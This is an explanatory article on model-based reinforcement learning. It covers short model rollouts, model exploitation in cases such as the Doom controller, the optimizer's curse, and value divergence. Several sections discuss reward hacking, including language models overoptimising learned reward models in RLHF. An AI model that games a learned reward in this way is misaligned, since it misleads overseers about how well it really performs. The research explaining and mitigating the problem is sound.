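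### Short rollouts from real states

Model-based agents can limit compounding by using the model for only a few steps at a time. The best-known version is Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), which Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) introduced in *When to Trust Your Model*. It builds on Dyna, a 1990 design by Richard Sutton in which an agent learns from a mixture of real and model-generated experience. MBPO repeats four steps:

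1. The current policy acts in the real environment, and the agent stores the transitions in a replay buffer.
2. At regular intervals, the agent retrains seven networks on the stored data. Each outputs a bell curve for the next state and the reward.
3. For every real step, the agent draws about 400 stored states at random. From each one, it runs the current policy in the model for *k* steps, picking one of the networks at random for each prediction.
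4. The agent updates its policy and critic 20 to 40 times per real step, mostly on the model's data. It uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular model-free method.

To guard against ordinary overfitting, MBPO stops training each network once its loss on held-out transitions no longer falls (*On Effective Scheduling of Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, 2021).

Every rollout starts from a state that the real system reached, so errors have only *k* steps to compound, even if the task lasts 1,000 steps. The critic estimates the return after those *k* steps. However, the starting states come from older policies and may differ from those the current policy would visit. *Model-based reinforcement learning* (Janner, 2020) describes the choice of *k* as a trade-off between this mismatch and the model's errors.

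Janner and colleagues derived a lower bound on the policy's real return that was highest at k = 0, with no model steps, so the theory did not initially support using a model. The derivation assumed that a model's error rises by twice the amount that the policy changes. They then trained models on one policy's data and tested them on the states of later policies. The more data a model had, the more slowly its error rose as the policy changed. A second version of the bound uses the model's error under the new policy directly. Its terms imply that taking at least one model step raises the bound if that error is smaller than the change in the policy, with both measured in total variation.

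In 2019, MBPO did as well on the four-legged Ant task after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. It learned the one-legged Hopper task from the equivalent of 14 minutes of experience and the two-legged Walker task from 40 minutes. Giving SAC a similarly high number of updates per step, but no model, sped it up only slightly.

On Hopper, the best schedule increased the rollout length *k* from 1 to 15 during training, but a constant *k* = 1 kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but these trained the policy less well than shorter ones, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to be useful. Later methods, such as the one in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024), adapt the length of each rollout to the model's measured uncertainty. Short rollouts can also do harm in offline learning, where the agent can't collect real data from the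 states where the rollouts end.

### The same method on a second benchmark

Janner and colleagues tested MBPO on OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium. The DeepMind Control Suite, another common collection of simulated robots, uses the same physics engine and has many similar tasks. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil ran MBPO on both with the same settings in *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2025). MBPO learned faster and reached higher returns than SAC on all six Gym tasks. But on six of the fifteen DeepMind Control tasks, it never improved on a randomly initialised policy, while SAC learned without difficulty.

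Compounding error can't explain this failure, because k was 1 throughout and the model was already wrong after one step. The error here is the length of the error in the predicted state and reward, as a percentage of the length of the true values, so a model that predicted zero for every value would score 100%. In Gym, the error settled well below 25%. It settled above 25% in four of the six failed tasks, and above 100% in the two hopper tasks.

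The critic's values also went badly wrong. Rewards in DeepMind Control lie between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 every true value lies between 0 and 100. MBPO's critics often predicted almost no return, and in some cases their values fell to around minus 100 million. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tried a series of fixes:

| Change to MBPO | Result |
|---|---|
| 174 combinations of model size, learning rate, retraining schedule and other settings, on one or two tasks | No consistent improvement in returns, even when the model's error fell |
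| Replacing the learned model with the simulator itself | Progress on tasks where MBPO had failed, but no consistent advantage over SAC on four of six tasks |
| Layer normalisation, which keeps the critic's internal signals in a standard range | Less extreme values, but no consistent advantage over SAC |
| Restarting the model from random weights every 20,000 steps | No difference |
| Restarting the policy and critic every 20,000 steps | Better than ordinary SAC on two four-legged tasks, but SAC with the same restarts did better on most tasks |

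Learned models can work on this benchmark. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil note that DreamerV3, which learns a latent dynamics model, performs very well on it. But Aligned Latent Models, which trains its policy on model-generated rollouts as MBPO does, also failed, making no progress on six of the tasks. It learned well when trained without those rollouts.

The same two researchers found a likely explanation later that year in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025). They trained MBPO's networks on data from a SAC agent that had learned to make a simulated humanoid stand up. The recorded rewards were well above zero, but the networks predicted rewards near zero.

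They traced this to the scale of the numbers the networks had to predict. One network predicts both the next state and the reward, and if the state's numbers are much larger, they dominate the loss and training does little to correct errors in the reward. The bell-curve loss did not compensate enough for this, even though it divides each squared error by a variance that the network can adjust separately for each output. Since 95% of the critic's training data came from the model, the critic learned that nothing earned any reward. Rescaling the state and the reward separately to a standard range brought the reward errors close to zero and stopped the critic's underestimates.

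The policy still lagged behind SAC, which led them to a second problem. Like most dynamics models, MBPO's networks predict the change in the state and add it to the current state. This usually helps, because most states change little in one step. On the humanoid task, however, it gave much higher predicted variances than predicting the next state directly. Lower variance does not prove a model is more accurate, but the policy's returns also improved after the switch to direct prediction.

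With both changes, MBPO still performed well in Gym and beat SAC on five of the seven tasks where it had previously failed. (The first paper reports six complete failures, and the second reports seven.) Rescaling alone gave small gains, and direct prediction alone gave almost none. Even with both changes, MBPO still failed on the two hopper tasks, but removing the robot's touch sensor readings let it match SAC on one of them. Contact forces jump abruptly when a foot lands, and a single bell curve represents these jumps poorly.

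The two papers' results are not fully consistent. In the first, even a perfect model gave no consistent advantage over SAC on four of six tasks, yet in the second, a repaired but imperfect model beat SAC on five of seven. The two comparisons used partly different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

### How much is due to scarce data?

Scarce data is probably not the main cause of the DeepMind Control failures. The large errors occurred on transitions from the replay buffer, which the model had trained on, so the model was failing to fit its training data. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil looked for model overfitting and found no significant overfitting on either benchmark. The reward predictions collapsed even on a successful agent's data, and the fix added no data.

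The failure may still have caused a shortage of useful data. A policy that never improves keeps visiting the same poor states, so the buffer fills with transitions that contain little information about standing or walking. Collecting more steps would not have helped much while the reward predictions stayed near zero.

On the humanoid task, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also tested two methods that use disagreement between the networks to discard or penalise unreliable predictions. Neither method did better than a random policy until the researchers added the same two fixes.

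Scarce data matters more in the experiments of Janner and colleagues, where models trained on more data stayed accurate under a wider range of policies. But even a large increase in data may let a model predict only a little further ahead. In the artificial environment of Timor and colleagues, a hundred times more data cut the squared error by 40%, which reduces the typical distance between prediction and truth by about 22%. If Δ in the earlier table fell by that much, a model of a system with K = 1 could predict 29% further before reaching the same error. With K = 1.05, the model would reach its old 50-step error limit at about step 55. Starting a new rollout from a real state removes the accumulated error entirely and needs no extra data.

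## Why do policies end up where the model is wrong?

A dynamics model can be accurate on nearly all of its data and still lead an agent to a bad policy, because the agent searches for the policy with the highest predicted return. A predicted return can be high because the policy is good or because the model overrates it, and the search favors both kinds of policy. Researchers call it model exploitation when a policy scores well in a learned model because of the model's errors but performs badly in reality.

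### Choosing the highest of many estimates

Suppose an agent compares ten policies that are all equally good. Its estimate of each return has an independent error drawn from a standard bell curve, so no single estimate is biased. But the agent picks the highest one, and the highest of ten such draws averages 1.54. On average, then, it overestimates the winner by about one and a half standard deviations. The overestimate grows with the number of options:

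| Equally good options | Average overestimate of the winner (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

The highest of *n* errors is below *x* only if all *n* are. This has probability Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the probability that one error is below *x*. For 100 options, this probability reaches one half at x = 2.46. For very large *n*, the average overestimate approaches √(2 log n), so it keeps growing slowly.

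Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, after *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), which showed that the chosen option tends to disappoint even when every estimate is unbiased. The paper's simplest example is the first row of the table. Nagabandi and colleagues' planner evaluated thousands of random action sequences before every step, so if the errors were independent and the sequences equally good, it would overestimate the sequence it chose by more than three standard deviations of the error.

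In practice the errors are correlated, because similar policies pass through similar states. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the estimates share part of their error, and this shared part does not affect which estimate is highest. The average overestimate is then multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With 100 options and ρ = 0.75, it falls from 2.5 to 1.25. But a dynamics model's errors are usually similar for neighbouring policies and different for distant ones, so an optimiser that improves a policy in small steps can move a long way toward policies that the model overestimates more and more.

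The options also usually differ in quality, which reduces the overestimate. With two options and standard normal errors, the average overestimate is 0.56 if the options are equally good, 0.21 if one is better by two standard deviations and 0.01 if it is better by four. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some wrong figures in the original paper but confirmed this pattern.

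With many options, suppose the true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have a standard deviation of σ. On average, a share 1/(1 + σ²) of the winner's apparent lead is real. The best of 100 options has a true value of 2.51 on average, and an agent that picks the highest estimate gets:

| Size of errors (σ) | Estimated value of the winner | True value of the winner |
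|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.52 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 2.80 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 7.93 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 25.2 | 0.25 |

Even in the last row, the winner is better than an average option, which has a value of 0. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, likewise describes the curse as an over-optimistic estimate, which need not lead to a bad decision. If all the errors are equally large, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice the agent can make.

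A learned model makes larger errors on some policies than on others. Suppose an agent has 100 familiar policies with a true return of 1 and errors of 0.1, and some unfamiliar policies with a true return of 0 and errors of 1. The highest estimate among the familiar policies is about 1.25. A single unfamiliar policy has an 11% chance of a higher estimate. With ten unfamiliar policies, the chance that at least one has a higher estimate is 67%, and with 100 it is almost certain. The agent then chooses a policy with a true return of 0 over one with a true return of 1.

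### Monsters that never fire

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) contains the best-known demonstration of model exploitation, which uses the video game Doom. The player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. They trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the player dies. Then they trained a controller with only 1,088 weights entirely inside this learned game.

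In Ha and Schmidhuber's first experiments, the controller found a way of moving in the learned model that kept the monsters from firing at all in some episodes. If a fireball started to form, the controller moved in a way that made the fireball vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. They explain that a policy like this usually visits states far from the training data, where the model is wrong. The controller also received the prediction network's internal state as an input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

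Their remedy was to make the model more random. The prediction network outputs a probability distribution over next frames and draws one from it, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each one in 100 episodes of the real game:

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
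| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random player averages 210 in the real game, so the controllers with almost perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. The best controller came from a model that was harder than the real game. Raising the temperature adds randomness, which makes tricks that exploit the model's errors less reliable, but at 1.30 the model was so difficult that the controller learned less. Finding the right temperature takes tests in the real game, which use up some of the real experience that the model was supposed to save.

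The score at the lowest temperature is only partly a case of exploitation, because the predicted monsters never fire, whatever the player does. Almost any policy gets a perfect score, so the controller didn't have to search for an error, and learning to dodge would not have improved its score.

The dataset was fairly large, at around two million frames if the random player survived about 210 steps per episode. But it probably contained few long stretches of successful dodging, which a good controller would encounter.

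### Training against several models

Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) showed a similar failure on simulated robots in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*. Their agent collected a few thousand real steps, fitted a network to all its data, improved the policy using the network's predictions until progress stopped, and then repeated the cycle. With a single network on the Swimmer task, the predicted return rose during policy training while the real return fell.

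This happened despite the usual precautions. They held out a third of the real data and stopped training the network once its error on that third stopped falling. They argue that such measures can't be enough, because they protect predictions only on states like those in the data, and policy training steers the agent away from those states. Testing the policy from held-out starting states helped only partly, because the same network, with the same errors, still scored the policy.

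ME-TRPO trains several networks on the same data, each with different starting weights and a different order of examples. At every step of a simulated rollout, it picks one network at random to predict the next state. Policy training stops when fewer than 70% of the networks predict an improvement. Five networks worked better than one, and results kept improving with 10 and 20, especially on the half-cheetah and the four-legged Ant. ME-TRPO matched leading model-free methods with about 100 times less data.

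On the half-cheetah, policies trained on the mean or median of the networks' predictions still got worse late in training. An average of five networks is still one fixed model, and a policy can exploit whatever errors remain in it. With random switching between networks, a policy benefits from exploiting an error only if the same behavior works in most of them. Switching does not protect against errors that all the networks share.

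Kurutach and colleagues also tried stopping policy training as soon as the real return stopped improving, which should entirely prevent the policy from exploiting the model's errors. This was not the best stopping rule because, they explain, it made the agent too cautious, so it explored less and learned a worse model.

However, exploration doesn't always produce useful data. Some agents explore optimistically, acting on whichever plausible model predicts the highest return. In *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues (2020) found that such an agent can fixate on the least accurate networks in an ensemble. Most of the experience it collects is then worthless or even harmful. Because the agent maximizes over both models and policies, both choices select for error. It matched the leading model-based methods only after the researchers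 made it less likely to exploit the weakest networks.

### Reversed rankings

Both experiments show exploitation in particular models. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, a theoretical paper from May 2026, asks whether any imperfect model can avoid it. Write J(π) for the average return of a policy π in reality and Ĵ(π) for its average return in the model. The paper calls the model exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

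$$J(\pi)>J(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad\hat J(\pi')>\hat J(\pi)$$

The model can therefore get every return wrong and still be safe, as long as it never reverses a ranking.

The main theorem shows that a model is almost always exploitable when the agent has many policies to choose from. It assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a policy set that includes at least one policy together with every slight variation of it. On such a set, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies in the same order as their real returns, or all policies have the same return, either in the model or in reality.

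The proof is based on two directions of change at each policy. One raises the real return fastest, and the other raises the predicted return fastest. If they differ, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other. Making that change and its opposite gives two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. If the directions agree throughout even a small region, the rankings must agree everywhere, because the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities.

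Limiting the agent to good policies doesn't help, because the theorem also applies to the set of all policies whose return is within any fixed distance of the best. It also applies to policies that choose actions almost deterministically.

This definition adapts one that Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022 for reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the reward it was given but badly by the standard its designers intended. It compares two dynamics under the same reward, instead of two reward functions under the same dynamics.

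Every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking. Suppose the learned model ranks policy π′ above π, but π is better in the real environment. One can keep the real dynamics and define a second reward that scores each state and action by how much more often π′ visits it than π does. This reward also ranks π′ above π.

The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose one reward function rewards pressing a left button and another rewards pressing a right button, regardless of the state. The best action differs between the two, but no error in the dynamics could cause that difference, because the next state never affects the reward.

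### How much a reversal costs

The theorem guarantees that a reversed pair exists, but not that the agent will choose badly. Suppose a policy has one setting *x*, its real return is 100 − 100(x − 0.50)², and the return predicted by the model peaks at 0.51. The model is exploitable because it ranks 0.51 above 0.50, but an agent that chooses 0.51 loses only 0.01 out of 100.

The safe planning horizon from the previous section separates trivial reversals from serious ones, because it rules out only those larger than a chosen margin *m*. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a largest one-step error of *e*, the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) can be at most

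$$H=\frac{1+m+\sqrt{(1-m)^2+4m/e}}{2}$$

A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(m/e), so halving the model's error raises this limit by only about 41%.

Within the safe horizon, the model's estimate of any policy's return is off by at most *m*. The estimate could be *m* too high for the agent's chosen policy and *m* too low for the best policy, so the agent can lose up to 2*m* by choosing the wrong one. In the earlier example, with a margin of 1 and a horizon of 11 steps, the agent could lose up to 2 out of a highest possible return of 11, or about 18%.

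The paper compares the theory with actual reversals in a small example with three states, a discount factor of 0.9 and a maximum return of 10. It considers only policies that use the same action probabilities in every state:

| Largest one-step error (*e*) | Largest actual reversal | Largest reversal the theory allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 7.83 |
| 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |
| 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |

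The model with the largest error causes a much smaller reversal than the model with an error of 0.64. These four cases can't show what is typical, because the two with reversals came from a computer search over random models.

The size of the reversal is also a poor measure of what the agent loses. The model with an error of 0.40 has no reversals because it predicts the same return for every policy, so the agent can't use it to choose between them. Suppose another model predicts returns of 50.1 and 50 for two policies whose real returns are 45 and 50. The size of the reversal is 0.1, the smaller of the two gaps, but the agent loses 5 by choosing the first policy.

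The theorem therefore shows that exploitation is possible almost everywhere, but it is weak evidence about how much damage exploitation usually does. Nagabandi and colleagues' cheetah ran well with a single imperfect network, whereas the Doom controller failed completely at low temperatures. The damage depends on how large the model's errors are among the policies the search can reach, compared with the real differences between those policies.

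### Reward models and the number of comparisons

The same problem arises when developers train language models on learned rewards, and researchers have measured how it depends on the amount of data. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers then optimise the language model for a high predicted reward.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model so they could check the true reward at any point. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices and optimised against them with reinforcement learning or best-of-*n*, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward.

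As optimisation continued, the gold reward rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gain followed

$$R=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's usual ones. (It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which here equals log n − (n − 1)/n.) The gain is highest at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the formula puts it back at zero.

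Gao, Schulman and Hilton expect that the fall comes mainly from answers unlike the training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, for example, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher long after extra length has stopped helping. Random error of equal size everywhere can't explain the fall. In the earlier table of 100 options, larger errors reduced the winner's true value but never made it worse than average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton use the same formula to show that, with normally distributed errors, the gold reward should keep rising with the predicted one.

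With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation. Training four times over the same comparisons made no difference to the gold reward, but using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. So the reward models were limited by how much information the comparisons contained. No clean formula was found for the effect of data.

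Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) argue in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the number of comparisons in a dataset limits how much reward a policy can gain. A dataset of *M* comparisons covers at most 2*M* answers, so it can't help anyone find an answer better than the best of those. If true rewards follow a bell curve, the best of 2*M* answers exceeds the average by at most √(2 log 2*M*) standard deviations. The achievable gain should therefore grow roughly like √(log *M*), however the reward model is trained.

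They tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using the gold reward to choose the best *n* for each reward model. With their smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward, while a linear function of *M* explained 57.1%. Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the comparisons contained random mistakes. The evidence for very slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) rises by only 40%. The larger datasets also covered more prompts, up to 1,000 instead of two, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied ones.

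The formula also suggests that developers should let the KL divergence grow in line with log M as they optimise. If it grows more slowly, they miss some of the possible gain, and if it grows faster, they risk over-optimisation.

A better reward model can also improve results without more comparisons. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) trained three reward models on 40,000 comparisons and tested them with best-of-*n*, for *n* up to 405. The standard model gave its chosen answers the highest predicted rewards of the three, but those answers got the lowest gold rewards. The answers chosen by a Bayesian version got the highest gold rewards.

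### Repairing a model with preferences

Human comparisons can also correct a dynamics model. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, start from the observation that people easily notice when a simulated object passes through a wall, even if they couldn't demonstrate the task themselves. Their method shows a judge two predicted transitions and asks which is more realistic. It then trains the model to give the preferred one a higher probability:

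$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_A-\ell_B)}}$$

Here ℓ is the log-probability that the dynamics model assigns to a transition. To learn from comparisons, a reward model uses the same formula with predicted rewards in place of ℓ.

The judge has to compare realism, not success. In a maze, a path that cuts through a wall reaches the goal sooner, so a judge asked which path did better at the task might prefer it and reinforce the error.

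A single comparison contains very little information about a transition. When RENEW started from an untrained model, it needed about a million comparisons to reach an error comparable to that of a model trained on 1,000 real transitions. It therefore starts from a trained model and collects comparisons mostly for states where the predictions of several networks differ.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested the repair on mazes of four sizes, with networks that had each learned from 500 transitions. All the repairs used 1,600 comparisons:

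| Maze | Correct predictions before repair | After comparisons from random states | After RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

RENEW's advantage over random states was smaller in the two largest mazes. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 comparisons from random states made the trained model worse, while RENEW reduced its error by about a third. On two simple control tasks with continuous states, random states worked better than RENEW when each question offered two candidates. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that random sampling already covers such small tasks well and that disagreement between networks is a noisier guide to error there.

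In these experiments, a program rather than a person judged each pair by its distance from the true next state, so it made no mistakes and could detect errors that a person would miss. The method would be useful where real transitions are dangerous or expensive to collect and the model's errors are easy to see. It would probably be much less useful where the errors are subtle, such as a 2% error in the predicted speed of a cheetah's knee.

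The maze experiments measured prediction accuracy and disagreement between networks, but did not include training a policy inside the repaired models. In the largest maze, about 5% of predictions were still wrong after the repair, and a policy search could exploit those errors.

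## Is overfitting what makes value functions fail when data is reused heavily?

Raising the update-to-data ratio, which means training for longer on the same limited data, often ruins the agent in practice. It should reduce the amount of real experience the agent needs, because each update should bring the critic a little closer to what the data supports.

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect on ten DeepMind Control tasks, where the highest possible return is 1,000. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), the model-free method inside MBPO, and gave it a million steps per task. Each score in the table is the average return of the middle half of the runs, which leaves out the extremes:

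| Updates per step | SAC | SAC with resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

Every agent collected the same number of steps, but plain SAC learned almost nothing when it made 256 updates per step. The last column gives scores for an agent that reset all its networks to random weights every 200,000 steps but kept its replay buffer. With these resets, 32 updates per step gave a score 30% higher than plain SAC's best. Heavy reuse can therefore improve learning, but training damages the weights in some way that a reset undoes, and researchers disagree about what that damage is.

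### Too much training on the first data

Nikishin and colleagues blame these failures on overfitting to early experience, which they call the primacy bias. In their most extreme test, an agent controlling a four-legged robot collected 100 transitions, made 100,000 updates on them, and then went back to one update per step. It had still not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

An agent that failed at nine updates per step had collected good enough data but was unable to learn from it. A fresh copy of the agent learned quickly from the same replay buffer and came close to the best possible performance. Nine updates per step also did no such harm to an agent that started with a full buffer, which suggests that heavy training is most dangerous while the buffer is small.

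Resetting the network's weights works because the agent keeps its replay buffer. After a reset, agents usually regained their earlier performance within a few thousand steps and often exceeded it. When the researchers emptied the buffer as well, the agents had to learn almost from scratch. Restoring the original starting weights worked as well as drawing new ones, so unlucky initial weights did not cause the original failure.

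The best number of layers to reset depends on the agent. SPR, which learns Atari games partly by predicting its own future internal features, did best when only the last of its five layers was reset, and its typical score rose from 0.38 to 0.48 of human level. DrQ, which controls simulated robots from images, improved its score from 569 to 762 when the last three of its seven layers were reset.

These experiments show that early training can harm later learning. They are weaker evidence that the harm is overfitting, because they include no measurement on held-out data, and the usual treatments for overfitting did badly:

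| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| SAC | 501 |
| SAC with weight decay | 412 |
| SAC with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training | 219 |
| SAC with resets | 656 |

Weight decay also did not help the robot trained on 100 transitions at any of the eleven strengths tested. If the network had only memorised noise, at least one of these strengths should probably have helped.

The success of resets doesn't show what caused the failure, because a reset erases every fault in the weights. Nikishin and colleagues show resets fixing two different problems. In one run, the critic's values exploded and stayed far too high for hundreds of thousands of steps. In another, the critic predicted almost no reward anywhere, although about 2% of the recorded trajectories had reached the goal.

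### Evidence from held-out data

*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* tests for overfitting more directly, using small problems, such as mazes and a simplified pendulum, for which the true values can be calculated. More samples gave better policies. An intermediate number of gradient steps per sample worked best. With too few, the agent learned slowly, and with too many, it learned quickly at first and then did worse.

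The researchers then estimated how much an agent could improve by stopping each round of training at the best point. They trained the critic to convergence, then picked the best intermediate version using the true error or the policy's true return. Real agents don't have this information, and even with it the improvement was modest. Overfitting hurt the agents' performance, but too much training was only part of the problem.

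Their results also support keeping old data. Validation error on the current policy's states was lowest when the critic trained on a replay buffer, even though much of the buffer came from earlier policies. Having a larger and more varied sample apparently mattered more than matching the current policy perfectly.

Li and colleagues looked for the same problem in simulated robots. Their main task was fish-swim, in which a fish has to reach a target, because heavy reuse did the most damage there. They recorded the data from one successful SAC agent with resets and used it to eliminate two other explanations:

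1. They fed the recording, in its original order, to new agents that made 1, 3, 9 or 20 updates per step. These agents had no influence on the data, so they could not have spoiled it by exploring badly. More updates still led to worse policies.
2. They shuffled the recording first, so that the mixture of data stayed the same throughout training. The pattern remained. A changing data distribution therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the critic's targets still changed as it learned.

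More updates per step raised the TD error on held-out transitions. They also lowered it on the training data, except at 20 updates per step. Higher held-out error with lower training error is the standard sign of overfitting.

Li and colleagues tested how well different measurements predict failure by using each one to choose among the four update ratios. They then ranked the chosen agent by its real return, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Choosing at random would give an average rank of 2.5.

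| Measurement used to choose | Average rank on fish-swim | Average rank on seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TD error on held-out data | 1.36 | 1.61 |
| Difference between estimated and actual returns | 2.22 | 1.70 |
| Extra value given to the policy's actions over the recorded ones | 2.28 | 1.82 |
| TD error on training data | 2.44 | 1.70 |

On fish-swim, held-out TD error was clearly the best predictor, and the others were little better than chance. Across seven tasks, it led the next best predictor by only 0.09, and both predictors' scores had standard errors of about 0.05. The seven-task result is therefore much weaker evidence for overfitting than the fish-swim result.

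Li and colleagues treat held-out TD error as a warning of failure, not as proof of overfitting. They think overfitting may occur alongside errors on untried actions or result from them.

A low TD error also doesn't guarantee accurate values, as the earlier example of a critic that overrates everything by 100 showed. Nauman, Ostaszewski and Cygan (2024), in *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic*, show that a critic's errors follow the same kind of recursion as the values:

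$$\text{value error now}=\text{TD error now}+\gamma\times\text{average value error at the next step}$$

With γ = 0.99, a steady TD error of 0.5 adds up to a value error of 50. TD errors that alternate between 0.5 and −0.5 mostly cancel, even though the squared TD error is the same in both cases.

Held-out TD error is still useful for choosing a regulariser. Li and colleagues trained five agents with different regularisers on one shared buffer and usually let the agent with the lowest held-out error act. The agents had to share a buffer because TD errors grow with the size of the rewards, so with separate buffers the rule might favour an agent that had found no reward. Over 13 tasks, this method had an average rank of 3.15 among seven methods, while the best single regulariser had 3.60. No regulariser was best on every task. Weight decay worked well on DeepMind Control, and dropout combined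 with layer normalisation worked well on Gym. The method chose badly on one task, in which a two-link pendulum has to swing upright.

### A loop that multiplies errors

When Hussing and colleagues repeated the experiment with too much early training, the critic was inaccurate even on its own training data, where an overfitted critic should be accurate. They collected 1,000 random transitions on a task in which a robotic finger spins an object, then made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates before normal training. The estimated values started at a reasonable level and then grew enormously, even for the recorded states and actions. The more of these updates the agent made, the longer it took to start learning afterwards. It could still recover slowly, unlike the four-legged robot, which never recovered.

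A small model shows how values can run away. Suppose the critic overrates the current state and action by *e*. Its target depends on its estimate for the next state and the policy's action there, discounted by γ. The same weights produce both estimates, so a rise in one usually raises the other. Let κ (kappa) be the rise in the next estimate for every unit of rise in the current one, and suppose that the next estimate is already too high by κe. If the agent now refits the critic until it matches the target, the new error is γκe. After *n* refits, it is

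$$e_n=(\gamma\kappa)^n\,e$$

With γ = 0.99, an initial error of 1 becomes:

| κ | Growth per refit | Error after 100 refits | Error after 1,000 refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 1.01 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1.02 | 1.0098 | 2.7 | 17,000 |
| 1.05 | 1.0395 | 48 | 7 × 10¹⁶ |

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, discounting shrinks errors by 1% at every refit. But if the next estimate rises 2% more than the current one, the errors grow. The loop becomes unstable once κ, the ratio of the next estimate's rise to the current one's, exceeds 1/γ, or about 1.0101.

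Each gradient update moves the critic only part of the way to its target. If each update closes 1% of the gap, the 17,000-fold growth takes roughly 100,000 updates. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how a critic's value estimates can look normal at first and later become extremely large.

The loop also explains why reuse matters. If the buffer contains the next state together with the policy's action there, that transition has its own target, which moves the estimate back towards the true value. If the agent has never tried that action there, nothing in the data corrects the estimate. An agent that makes one update per step may soon try the action and collect the data needed to correct the error, but one that makes 100,000 updates between steps can repeat the loop many times before then.

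*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) describes the same loop and calls it self-excitation. It reports that critics without normalisation tend to give high values to extreme actions, such as full torque on a motor. The policy then moves towards those actions and settles on them, which keeps the loop going. *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (2019) likewise connects divergence to how strongly an update for one state and action changes the estimates for others.

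Hussing and colleagues tested whether untried actions start the growth in values. During the long early training, they added a penalty that kept the policy close to the recorded actions. The values still grew, but much less. The researchers suspect that Adam, the standard optimiser for such networks, caused the remaining growth, because its running averages of past gradients can keep pushing the values upwards.

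### Why feature normalisation helps

A critic's last layer multiplies a list of internal features, φ(s, a), by a list of weights, *w*, and adds up the results. Suppose an update changes only *w* and uses a single transition. The update adds a multiple of φ(s, a) to *w*, and the spill-over to the next state and action is then

$$\kappa=\frac{\varphi(s',a')\cdot\varphi(s,a)}{\|\varphi(s,a)\|^2}=\frac{\|\varphi(s',a')\|}{\|\varphi(s,a)\|}\cos\theta$$

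where θ is the angle between the two lists of features. If they point in the same direction and the next one is 2% longer, κ is 1.02. The policy may well make this more likely, because it looks for actions with high values, and longer features can produce higher values.

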